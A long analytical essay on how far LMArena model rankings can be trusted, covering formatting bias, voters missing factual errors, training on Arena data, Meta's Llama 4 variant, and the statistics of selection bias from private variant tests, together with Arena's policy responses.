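Formatting mattered less in longer conversations. Controlling for the other features, one standard deviation more bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after a single prompt, but by only 3.1% when they voted after several. People choose whether to continue a conversation, so this doesn't prove that continuing makes them less influenced by formatting. Either way, using one coefficient for all battles would correct too much in some and too little in others.

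Applying every adjustment at once moved 36 of the 116 French-tested models by at least ten places. On Compar:IA's public site in July 2026, style control raised OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and dropped Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, but only because they already expect it from other tests.

Zilinskas and colleagues therefore checked whether adjustment brought the ranking closer to benchmarks that don't use votes. Their broadest comparison covered 38 models and used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The rank correlation was 0.717 for the raw scores, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after adjusting for everything. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation slightly on all seven of their measures, but each difference was compatible with no change. The 38 models did not include GPT-5.3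 or Mistral Medium, so the comparison can't settle the most striking cases. Still, if style control mainly removed bias, one would expect the correlation to rise at least slightly, and there is no sign that it did. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

How much the adjustment should remove also depends on what the ranking is for. Caoui used Arena votes to estimate how much more value people got from the language models available in July 2025 than from those of a year earlier. Improvements in intelligence, which he measured by benchmark scores, reasoning ability and the amount of text a model can take in, accounted for 61% of the gain for the average user. The rest came from tone, readability, formatting and similar features.

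Intelligence accounted for 71% of the gain in coding and 68% in mathematics, but in practical guidance 44% to 47% of the gain came from the way models wrote. Someone choosing a model to explain a tenancy agreement may want to count improvements in writing, while someone using the ranking to track progress in reasoning would want to exclude them. These estimates depend on votes reflecting what benefits people, which is less reliable when voters can't tell that an answer is wrong.

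### Whether voters notice errors

Surge AI, which sells human evaluation and so competes with Arena, claims in a post that voters mostly skim answers for two seconds and reward length, bold text and emojis. In one of its examples, the winning answer says that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so the voter did choose a bad answer.

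Surge AI also reports that it disagreed with 52% of 500 votes, which is hard to interpret. If every vote picked a winner, its reviewers agreed with voters slightly less often than chance, which would be odd even if voters paid no attention. *Search Arena* (2025) found that experts agreed with 68% of non-tied votes in a small sample of search answers.

There is independent evidence that people miss errors. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, gave deliberately flawed answers to crowd workers, experts and LLM judges. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 12 responses that made factual claims and found errors in nine. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a figure that was slightly off or an invented book by a real author. Two users chose the option with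 the most mistakes, but another, an expert on Italian comics, kept questioning the model until it made something up. Twelve responses are too few to estimate how often errors go unnoticed, though it makes sense that an expert would be better at exposing them. Most conversations in the study were about things like recipes, places to visit and feelings rather than facts.

Voters seem to want accuracy. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) inferred the reasons behind Arena votes and found mainly clarity, thoroughness, accuracy and conciseness. This suggests that voters don't simply prefer long answers, though those who value accuracy can still misjudge it.

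Fradkin and colleagues provide the best estimate of how much accuracy affects votes. They had a language model, GLM 5.2, score the accuracy of each answer in their Arena data from 0 to 10, then estimated the effects of accuracy and style together. If two answers came from the same model and had the same style, a typical voter would choose one that scored 7 over one that scored 3 in 73% of cases, but would choose one that scored 10 over one that scored 7 in only 57%. Voters therefore reject bad answers fairly reliably but often miss or forgive smaller errors.

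Length could outweigh those smaller errors. With accuracy held fixed, an answer one standard deviation longer (roughly three times as long, judging by the spread of lengths in the data) won 60% of the time. Based on the combined coefficients, a longer answer that scored 7 would get about 52% of the votes against a perfect answer of ordinary length, while one that scored 3 would get only about 29%.

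An estimated 16% of voters gave accuracy no weight, although some of that apparent indifference may come from the judge's mistakes in scoring accuracy. A second, stronger model agreed with the judge on whether accuracy was low, middling or high for about 81% of answers, but the two often disagreed about the middling ones. Errors also reduced an answer's chance of winning less on the kinds of prompt where long, heavily formatted answers tend to win. On those prompts, a perfect answer's win rate against one that scored 7 fell from 57% to 54%.

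Style control can remove the reward for length, but it can't make up for voters' lack of knowledge. If a voter misses an error and the formula doesn't account for it, the wrong answer has as good a chance of winning as the right one.

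## Detecting models trained for the arena's prompts and voters

Training on Arena's data could make a model more helpful in general or only better at winning Arena votes, and the leaderboard would show the same gain either way. To tell which happened, someone has to compare the model before and after the training, both on Arena and in some other use.

### An experiment with Arena data

Singh and colleagues came close to doing this. They took a 7-billion-parameter base model used for Cohere's Command models and further trained, or fine-tuned, three copies on example conversations. The copies differed only in the share of examples that came from Arena battles, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers instruction following, mathematics, code and several languages. Each copy trained on about 166,000 examples, in 1,300 steps of 128.

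The team tested the copies on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts taken from Arena. An LLM judge, GPT-4o, compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The team also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, to see whether any gains carried over beyond Arena-Hard.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
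|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%, which is the figure often quoted from the paper. If people voted as the judge did, that rise would be worth about 204 points on Arena's scale. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the first increase, though it may have contributed to the second.

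Singh and colleagues call their estimate conservative. They did not search for the best training settings, and they think some companies may have five to ten times as much Arena data as the study used. But the first 30% produced nearly three-quarters of the gain, so further data may add less and less. That 30% came to about 50,000 examples, and Arena's public release from the summer of 2024 contains 106,000 battles, so a developer with no special access could perhaps get much of the benefit.

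The evidence that the gains were narrow is weaker. Singh and colleagues conclude from the MMLU scores that the benefits of Arena data are highly specific. But MMLU is multiple choice, so a model that had learned to write better letters would probably score the same as before. The copy with the most Arena data also lost less on MMLU than the copy with 30%, so the losses don't grow with the amount of Arena data. Testing the models on open-ended requests from people who don't use Arena would have been a better check.

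Arena objected that the experiment tested models on Arena-Hard, a static benchmark with 500 prompts, an LLM judge and no human votes, and so gave no evidence about Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had chosen Arena-Hard because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. That is a good reason to expect some gain in live battles, but a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that a model trained on Arena data will improve as much with voters as with the LLM judge. Battles also contain many answers from OpenAI's models, and a judge made by OpenAI may favour answers that resemble them.

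The experiment therefore shows that Arena data can make a small model much better at Arena's kind of prompt, according to one judge. The effect on human votes is probably positive, but its size is unknown. If its true lead were 204 points, the copy with 70% Arena data would win about 76% of its battles against the copy with none, and just 100 decisive votes would be enough to show that difference. Singh and colleagues were testing other models on Arena at the time, but they evaluated these three only with the judge.

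A developer can also use the data without training on it directly. It could give more weight to material from other sources that resembles what Arena's visitors ask, or generate thousands of synthetic prompts modeled on a few real ones. Searching a model's training data for Arena prompts would miss both.

### Who receives the data

By spring 2025, Arena had collected roughly 3 million votes, which involved about 6 million requests to models, two for each battle. Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from its models' share of the battles.

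| Recipient | Estimated share of the data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All proprietary models, including those of OpenAI and Google | 61.4% |
| 83 open-weight models combined | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models combined | 8.9% |

On these figures OpenAI's models received about 1.2 million requests, while the average open-weight model received about 21,000.

Arena said that the paper put open models at 8.8% and that the true figure was 40.9%, because the paper had left out models such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download. The disagreement is mostly about whether open-weight models count as open. The paper's current version lists open-weight and fully open-source models separately, and together they come to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

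Even so, a developer's share of battles can be a poor guide to what data it receives. Developers that ran their own models got every prompt sent to them, but those whose models were hosted by another company had to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of their models' battles. In the extreme case where every open-weight developer was in that position, their 29.7% share would shrink to about 6%. Running a model doesn't reveal how visitors voted, though, because each request contains only the prompt.

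A developer can increase its share of the prompts by entering more models. Cohere collected 5.9% of the prompts with one test variant and 19.4% with three. The share also depends on which models Arena chooses to show. On 28 February 2025, a preview of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 battles that Singh and colleagues sampled. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest companies often have several of these models. This policy is sensible for a free website, but it also gives the most data to the developers who are already ahead.

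### Llama 4

The best-known case of tuning to the arena began on 5 April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's announcement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, promoted Maverick partly by citing the Arena score of "an experimental chat version". That version scored 1417, which put it second, just below Gemini 2.5 Pro and above GPT-4o. Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site beforehand.

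Readers of Meta's documentation then noticed that the version on Arena was not the one people could download. The fine print described the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel said the company experimented with "all types of custom variants" and that this one also performed well on Arena.

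Within days, Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to test the public version. In a statement quoted by Willison, Arena said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. According to The Verge, the rules at the time did not explicitly forbid what Meta had done.

In the battles, the customised version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. By 12 April the public version had been ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* notes that this was below two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

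Style control would have caught only a little of this, because it lowered the customised version only from second to fifth, still far above the public version's 32nd. Most of the advantage must have come from something that the controls for length and formatting don't measure, which may have been tone or better conversational ability.

Nobody outside Meta could check whether the customised version was also better at other things, because Meta hadn't released it. Willison told The Verge that its score was "completely worthless to me" for this reason. The case is clear evidence that tuning can move a model by about thirty places, and that a company advertised one model with another model's score. It is much weaker evidence of overfitting, which would require the customised version to be no better at other things, or worse at them.

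The public version did reasonably well outside the Arena. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks it 15th of 101 models at its release, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch's list and the Arena's include different models, so this rank isn't directly comparable with either of the Arena ranks. The model did poorly on a test of understanding long stories, where it answered 28.1% of questions correctly at a length of 120,000 tokens, against 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

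Meta was also rumoured to have trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said that this was "simply not true" and blamed uneven results on early problems with the services that hosted the models. He was denying that the models had memorised the test, which is compatible with what happened on Arena. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the results had been "fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks.

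LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of 27 May 2025 limited the ranking to publicly available models, but it did not require the tested version to be the released one. The policy's 30 April 2026 version does require this, at least for models that first become available on Arena. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ.

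Under the newer rule, a score should belong to a model people can use, but the rule doesn't limit how a developer trains that model. Meta would have satisfied the rule by releasing the chatty version to everyone, without changing its tuning.

### What developers train on

Companies rarely publish their training data in detail, but Nvidia did describe using prompts from LMSYS, Arena's original research group. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) explains that the company mixed its synthetic prompts with real ones from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the group's public collection of conversations, to reflect what real users ask. Nvidia used some prompts to train the model on example answers and others to train it on which of two answers is better. When another model answered both the synthetic and the real prompts, its answers to the real ones were less helpful on average, which suggests that the real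 prompts were harder. Training on harder, more realistic prompts could well make a model better for everyone.

More recent evidence is less direct. AI CERTs summarises a July 2025 Business Insider report about contractors whose work was meant to raise Grok 3's place in a coding ranking. They allegedly supplied prompts resembling the tasks in Arena's web-development contest. Arena's chief executive called such data collection a normal part of developing a model. If the report is right, a developer can tune a model to the arena by paying people to imitate its visitors, and restricting access to Arena's own data wouldn't prevent this.

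OpenAI had a larger source of votes than Arena. According to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, the company trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT displayed millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. This result supports the suspicion that a model can learn to win comparisons without getting better at harder tasks, although the votes weren't from Arena.

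LMArena's *New Product* says that Arena's paid evaluations, which are meant to help customers improve their models, include representative samples of user feedback. Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* lists OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the customers. It would be surprising if none of this feedback influenced training, but access doesn't show how a company used the data, and the leading developers haven't said how much of their models' scores comes from it.

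### Progress or overfitting

Arena doesn't regard any of this as a fault. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it said that if testing and data help models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". In its written reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena added that any sizeable gain in score must come from substantial improvements to the model. That is true by definition if improvement means winning more of Arena's votes, but it needs evidence if improvement means being more useful.

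Critics doubt that the votes track usefulness closely enough. Singh and colleagues describe the result as overfitting to Arena. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, and are weak evidence of how models perform on long tasks with real consequences. *Who Defines "Best"?* argues that votes reward apparent helpfulness while putting only weak pressure on models to be correct, honest and safe. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy became suspicious because a Gemini model that was far ahead on Arena seemed worse in his own use than Claude 3.5, which ranked much lower. His experience can show that the ranking didn't fit his own use, but not that it was wrong in general.

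Both sides could be right about the same model, because the value of tuning depends on how closely Arena's prompts and voters match the intended use. Suppose a developer tunes a model to Arena and finds that it has become better at everyday writing but worse with long documents. The figures below are invented.

| Kind of request | Tuned version's win rate | Share of requests on Arena | Share at a tenancy advice office |
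|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday writing | 60% | 60% | 15% |
| Short questions | 55% | 35% | 25% |
| Long documents | 45% | 5% | 60% |
| All requests | | 57.5% win rate | 49.8% win rate |

The tuned version leads by about 53 points on Arena, twice the gap between first and tenth place in late November 2026. The tuning has not helped the advice office. But it is a real improvement for someone who mostly wants help with everyday writing, and it would be odd to call that overfitting.

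Arena's prompts differ from those in many other uses of language models. At the time of the Cohere-led study, the site accepted at most 12,000 characters, or about 2,000 words, which ruled out a long tenancy agreement. According to the study, software developers are overrepresented among Arena's users. The study cites a count that found dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer in 33,000 early conversations.

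The voters are also self-selected because, as Fradkin and colleagues point out, the data reflect people's decisions both to use Arena and to vote. Even typical visitors vote before they know whether the response worked. A tenant with a broken boiler, for example, chooses the complaint letter that she thinks will work, and Arena has no record of whether the landlord sent a plumber.

### A test on other users

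A developer could find out fairly cheaply whether its tuning helps the people it is meant to serve. The tenancy advice office is again a convenient example:

1. Keep the version from before the tuning, and change nothing else about the model.
2. Collect new prompts from Arena's visitors and from the office's advisers.
3. Have both versions answer all the prompts.
4. Show the answers without names and in random order, and have visitors and advisers each vote on both sets of prompts.
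5. Have a housing lawyer mark the errors in a sample of the answers.

If the advisers prefer the tuned version on their own prompts about as often as the visitors do on theirs, the gain has carried over. If the advisers prefer it only on Arena's prompts, the tuning helps with Arena's requests but not with the advisers'. If the visitors prefer it but the advisers don't on either set, the two groups have different tastes. The lawyer's marks are a check on the votes, because both groups might prefer the tuned version even though it makes more mistakes.

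With the invented figures above, the test would have to distinguish a 57.5% win rate among visitors from a rate of about 50% among advisers. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, it would need roughly 700 decisive votes from each group, with each group voting on its own prompts, and more if each person voted many times.

Outsiders usually can't run this test because they don't have the earlier version. They can compare a model's rank on Arena with its rank elsewhere, but a large gap has several possible explanations. Among ten models in *RSI Arena*, people's ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with overall progress on benchmarks but only 0.10 with scores on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. *RSI Arena* suggests this is because most benchmarks test one skill with a fixed answer format, while people judge whole answers to their own questions. A model can therefore rank high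 with voters and low on a mathematics test without having been tuned to the arena. The Llama 4 case was easier to spot because Meta had released a second version under the same name, which Arena could test in the same way.

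## Handling private tests before release

Private variants are unreleased models that Arena runs in battles under code names. Voters don't learn who made them, and only the developer receives their scores. A developer that tests many variants and releases the one with the highest score benefits from noise, because that score is probably partly luck.

Arena and the Cohere-led team argued in public about this in spring 2025. Both sides accepted that the effect exists but disagreed about its size and what Arena should publish.

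### Why developers and Arena want private tests

A developer often finishes training with several candidate models. Singh and colleagues explain that each tends to be better at different tasks, so choosing one is a compromise, and a clear lead on Arena can decide the choice. A high score is also valuable in itself. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

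Arena gets models that visitors can't try anywhere else. LMArena says in its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an earlier version of its rules, that previews encourage people to take part and let them give feedback before a release.

Singh and colleagues investigated how common private tests were by collecting battles from January to March 2025 and asking the unnamed models who had built them. The team attributed 27 variants to Meta, all in the month before Llama 4 came out, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on the separate ranking for tasks with images. The startup Reka had one, and the team found none from academic laboratories.

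Models can be wrong about who made them, so these counts are approximate. They also cover only three months, which included Meta's preparations for a big release. Arena removes private battles from the data it publishes, so outsiders can't use that data to check the counts.

The team suspects the practice began earlier. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, lost it to OpenAI on 20 November, and regained it with another version a day later. Such quick changes are easier to explain if companies were testing several versions at once, but this is only circumstantial evidence.

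### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer tests identical copies of a model whose true score is μ. Each measured score is μ plus a random error that averages zero. The highest score is never lower than the first copy's score and is sometimes higher, so its average is above μ.

For two copies with measured scores X₁ and X₂, the size of the bias follows from an identity:

max(X₁, X₂) = (X₁ + X₂) / 2 + |X₁ − X₂| / 2

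The first term averages μ. The second is never negative, and it averages s/√π, or 0.56s, if the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard error s. Under the same assumptions, the average bias rises to 1.54s for the best of 10 copies, 2.00s for the best of 27 and 2.25s for the best of 50.

On Arena's scale, the standard error s of a variant's score is roughly 347/√n points after n decisive votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000. The highest-scoring of 50 identical variants would therefore look about 14 points better than it is.

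| Identical variants tested | Average bias after 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

The bias depends more on the number of votes than on the number of variants. Going from 10 variants to 50 raises it by less than half, while cutting the votes from 3,000 to 1,000 raises it by almost three-quarters.

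Arena ran its own simulation, based on real votes, and got a bias of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Ties could explain why this is lower than 14 points. If 35% of the 3,000 votes are ties and count as half wins, the standard error falls to about 5.1 points and the bias to 11.5.

A third estimate agrees. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, resampled 4,676 Arena battles to find how much a developer could gain by keeping the best of 27 scores. The gain was 45 points with a median of only 163 battles per model. Projected to 3,464 votes, the median when a model joins the live ranking, it was 10 points. The formula with 35% ties gives 44 and 9.5. (Messing also gives a figure of 56 points, but that is for a single LLM judge in place of the voters.)

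A developer that tests dozens of near-identical variants can therefore expect to gain about 10 points if its published score is based on the test votes. In the late-November ranking, 10 extra points would have moved Claude Opus 4.7 from tenth place to fifth.

### Live questions make the luck worse

Variants of a model tested on a static benchmark all answer the same questions, and questions that happen to suit one variant probably suit the others too. Chance therefore shifts their scores in similar ways, so picking the highest score inflates the result less than it does on Arena, where each variant is scored on its own battles.

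*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) measured how strongly the errors in related models' scores are correlated. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by fixed tests, the average correlations within 12 model families were between 0.66 and 0.86. On Arena, the correlations for five pairs of models from the same companies were between −0.05 and −0.02, which is effectively zero. A correlation of 0.7 would reduce the bias from picking the best score by almost half.

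The feature that protects Arena against memorisation therefore makes it more exposed to selection on noise, if the standard errors are the same.

Yang and Chen also calculate how large a lead must be to count as evidence that a developer's model is better than a particular rival. If the developer tested only one version, a lead of 1.64 standard errors is enough at the usual 5% level. If it secretly tested 27 versions and chose the best, the lead must be about 2.7 standard errors, assuming the versions' errors are unrelated. For two models with 3,000 decisive votes each, those thresholds are about 15 and 24 points.

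They applied these thresholds to a public set of 135,632 Arena battles. Most gaps between neighbouring models near the top were no more than 1.4 standard errors, too small to pass even the easier test. The gap between first and second place was 2.47 standard errors and passed only the easier test. Only one gap, of 3.9 standard errors, passed both. So for most neighbours in the ranking, ordinary uncertainty makes the order doubtful even without considering hidden variants.

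### Luck and real differences

Real variants are rarely identical. If one of them is better, choosing it is a sensible use of the test, and the part of the gain that comes from its higher quality will remain after new votes.

Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of τ, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of s. If both are normally distributed, the share of the top scorer's lead over the average variant that is real is, on average,

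τ² / (τ² + s²)

The rest is luck. For 27 variants with 3,000 decisive votes each, the split would be:

| Standard deviation of true scores | Top scorer's measured lead over the average variant | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 13 points | 0 points | 13 points |
| 10 points | 24 points | 17 points | 7 points |
| 20 points | 42 points | 38 points | 4 points |

When variants differ more, a developer gains more from testing them privately, and a smaller share of the gain comes from luck. A large gain therefore mostly reflects real differences between the variants, though only in how well they do with Arena's voters. If a variant wins because it was tuned to those voters, collecting new votes would not remove its advantage.

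Singh and colleagues illustrated the problem with two simulations. In the first, the best score among variants averaging 1200 rose steadily as the number tested increased to 50. In the second, a company whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger rival because it could test several variants and publish the best, while the rival submitted only one.

The simulated variants differed in true strength, so the weaker company may really have released the better model. The second simulation therefore supports an argument about unequal access better than one about false scores. The stronger company could have tested its own candidates if it had known this was allowed.

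### Two experiments on the live site

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on Arena itself. In March 2025, Cohere submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model that accepts images and text, without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models ranked between them.

Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. With that much uncertainty, the scores of two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a gap that size shows how a developer could gain a few places by submitting a model twice and keeping the higher score.

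The team then submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Both had been serious candidates for release, and each was slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The margin of error on the difference is about 34 points, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole 38-point gap, though it may well have contributed. Cohere couldn't have known from these scores alone how much of the gap would last.

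### Arena's reply

Arena's strongest objection was to the size of the simulated gain. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena interpreted the first simulation as showing a 100-point gain from 20 variants, and argued that this result depended entirely on the spread the researchers had given the scores. The arithmetic supports Arena. For picking the best of 20 to yield a 100-point gain, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 54 points, but after 3,000 votes measurement error produces a standard deviation of only about 6.

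The paper is inconsistent about the size of the simulated gain, which is another reason not to quote a figure from it. But Arena itself estimates the bias at 11 points, which is enough to change the order of closely matched models.

The note also objected that the simulation mixed real differences with luck, and argued that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the whole gain as false, but it doesn't address the complaint that some companies had many more chances than others to find their best model.

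Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlapped, so there was no evidence that the two copies differed. This is true, and the experiment relied on it, because the gap between the scores of two equally good copies could come only from noise. A developer exploits this noise by keeping the higher score. A confidence interval describes the uncertainty in one score and does not correct for the developer having chosen that score from several.

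Singh and colleagues called the testing policy undisclosed. Arena replied that its rules for unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, but promised that a future version of the rules would state explicitly that every developer could test multiple variants. A developer might reasonably have read the earlier rules without realizing this, so the criticism was at least partly right.

Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could submit as many variants as it liked while there was capacity, and that larger companies submit more because they build more. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, including those that handle images, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. These figures weaken the claim that Arena reserved private tests for a few favoured companies, but they don't show that smaller developers knew about the option.

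Arena's reply was least satisfactory on withdrawn scores. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to stop developers from withdrawing results, keep every tested variant's score permanently visible, and limit the number of variants per developer. Arena answered that it had always published results only for publicly available models, which describes the practice the critics objected to without defending it.

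Arena has reasons to withhold private test scores. Readers can't use an unreleased model, and a company might stop testing if a failed experiment would be permanently attached to its name. Arena could avoid both problems by publishing the scores without describing the variants. If the scores of 27 variants had a standard deviation of 6 points, readers could see that noise alone would produce that much spread and that the winner's lead was probably luck. If the standard deviation were 20 points, most of the lead would be real.

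Knowing even just the number of variants a developer tested would help. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask developers for this number and for a record of how they fixed the list of candidates before seeing any results, though they add that a declared number doesn't prove that the developer followed the procedure. They also suggest collecting separate data to confirm the winner's score, which avoids the need for a correction.

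### How quickly new votes remove the luck

Arena relied heavily on this last remedy, saying that selection bias "quickly goes to zero" because it keeps collecting votes. How quickly the bias shrinks depends on whether the old votes still count.

If Arena discards the chosen variant's test votes and scores it only on new ones, the bias disappears immediately. The new score has its own error, but that error is as likely to be negative as positive. If Arena keeps the test votes, the luck is only diluted:

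remaining bias = original bias × test votes / (test votes + new votes)

Suppose a variant enters the ranking with 3,000 test votes and a score that is 14 points too high by luck. The excess falls to about 8.5 points after 2,000 new votes, about 4 after 7,000, and 1.4 after 27,000. Gemini 4 Carbon led the late-November ranking with only 4,255 votes in total, so a new model can reach first place long before such a bias has faded.

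Before the dispute, Arena announced a privately tested model's score once the model had received 2,000 votes, including those from private testing. The first public score could therefore rest mainly on the votes that had led the developer to choose the model. If a developer had tested 27 identical variants and chosen the highest-scoring one, its score would have been inflated by about 12 to 16 points on average, depending on the share of ties.

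In its reply, Arena promised to mark such a score as provisional until the model had another 2,000 votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. A cutoff of about 10 is fairly sensible, because discarding the test votes removes bias but makes the score noisier. If the variants are identical and there are as many new votes as test votes, keeping both gives a smaller typical error for up to about 12 variants, and discarding the test votes is better beyond that.

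But the extra noise is probably better than the bias in a ranking meant to compare companies, because it affects every developer alike, whereas the bias always favours the one that tested more variants.

### The policy in 2026

Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 still allows private testing but adds conditions. Arena gives each variant its own anonymous label and collects at least 1,000 votes on it, unless the developer withdraws the variant first. Arena then shares the results privately and removes the variant from the site. Every developer may test several variants, subject to what Arena calls its system's constraints, but the policy sets no numerical limit.

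If the developer later releases a tested model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes. This improves on the earlier rule, which applied only if the developer had tested more than 10 variants. But the policy doesn't specify how many new votes are enough, or whether Arena stops counting the test votes when it removes the label. If it keeps counting them, the model can lose its "preliminary" label while several points of its score are still due to luck.

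A developer can also have a score published before the model's general release. It must meet these conditions:

1. The model is available in Arena's direct chat when the score appears.
2. The developer announces publicly that general release will follow within two weeks.
3. It confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.
4. It gives Arena access to the model for at least 30 days.

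If the developer misses the deadline, releases a different model or ends access early, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version. The two-week rule prevents a company from spending months advertising the high rank of a model that nobody else can use.

If a developer made only a small change to a model, votes alone might not reveal it, so Arena would have trouble enforcing the written confirmation. With 3,000 decisive votes before release and 3,000 after, the two scores of an unchanged model could easily differ by 18 points. If the developer had picked the model from many variants, its score would also tend to fall after release, even if it were unchanged. A modest drop is therefore poor evidence that the developer switched models.

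The sampling rules require every battle to include a public model and at least a fifth of battles to include two, so private variants can supply at most 40% of the answers. Two private variants never face each other, so a developer has to compare its candidates through their results against public models. This takes more votes than direct battles would and makes the choice between candidates depend more on luck.

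Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the process, and Arena will publish the score. Developers can still withdraw unreleased models, so the 2026 rules don't prevent selective disclosure before release, which is where the critics had found it.

A later version of Arena's policy keeps the testing rules and limits the ranking to developers' own foundation models that are available worldwide. It also removes a line that let the developer of a public model choose the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's request.

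LMArena's earlier policy was to release every vote behind the public ranking from July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce the ranking. In its 2026 policy, Arena promises only a fraction of the data. A complete list of votes with dates would show outsiders whether votes from before a model's release still count towards its score.

### Copies on the public list

A developer can also benefit from luck without private tests, by releasing several near-identical models and advertising whichever ranks highest. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, simulated this using Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026. They treated those scores as the models' true strengths, added one to five copies of a model, generated new votes and recomputed the ranking.

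Some models rose seven or more places with a single extra copy. Each further copy also helped, but by a little less. The gains were larger in the rankings for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, which had no more than 30 votes for each pair of models. When many models have similar scores, a seven-place rise may correspond to only a few points.

Discarding test votes wouldn't prevent this, because every copy is public and gets its own new votes. Hays and colleagues propose that each developer rank its own models in advance. Arena would cap each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it.

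Suppose a developer submits two identical copies of a model, X and Y, and ranks X first. If X scores 1507 and Y scores 1495, the rule changes neither score. If X scores 1495 and Y scores 1507, the rule lowers Y to 1495. Either way, the developer's best score is the one X received, just as if it had submitted X alone.

The rule can penalize honest developers. If a company's best model gets an unlucky score, it can pull down the company's slightly weaker open-weight model, which would otherwise have led the ranking of open models. The company would then have a reason to misreport which model is better. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the rule only when the two models' confidence intervals overlap, or separately within each ranking. In their simulations, the basic rule removed most of the benefit of submitting copies and made the overall ranking more accurate, even when developers sometimes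 misjudged their own models.

Under this system, private tests would help developers rank their own models. Hays and colleagues consider such tests harmless as long as the votes don't count towards the public ranking.

### When the contestants are customers

Arena began selling evaluations after the dispute with the Cohere-led team. Some companies that test private variants are now its customers, and Arena doesn't mention this conflict of interest in its testing policy.

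Blind public votes and open code make it hard for a customer to buy a better score directly. The risk is greater where the rules leave decisions to Arena's judgement, including how many private variants it has capacity for, when a model has enough new votes, and which public models should appear more often. A generous decision on any of these could help a paying customer without any false votes, and outsiders would struggle to notice. There is no public evidence that Arena has favoured customers this way, but it publishes too little about private tests for outsiders to rule it out.

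Arena could make favouritism much easier to detect by publishing how many variants each developer tested, whether that developer was a customer, and how many new votes a score needs before it is final. This would reveal nothing about an unreleased model's design. Excluding test votes from public scores would also reduce what a customer could gain from extra tests, since a lucky result would no longer carry over into the ranking.

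## Guarding against careless and planted votes

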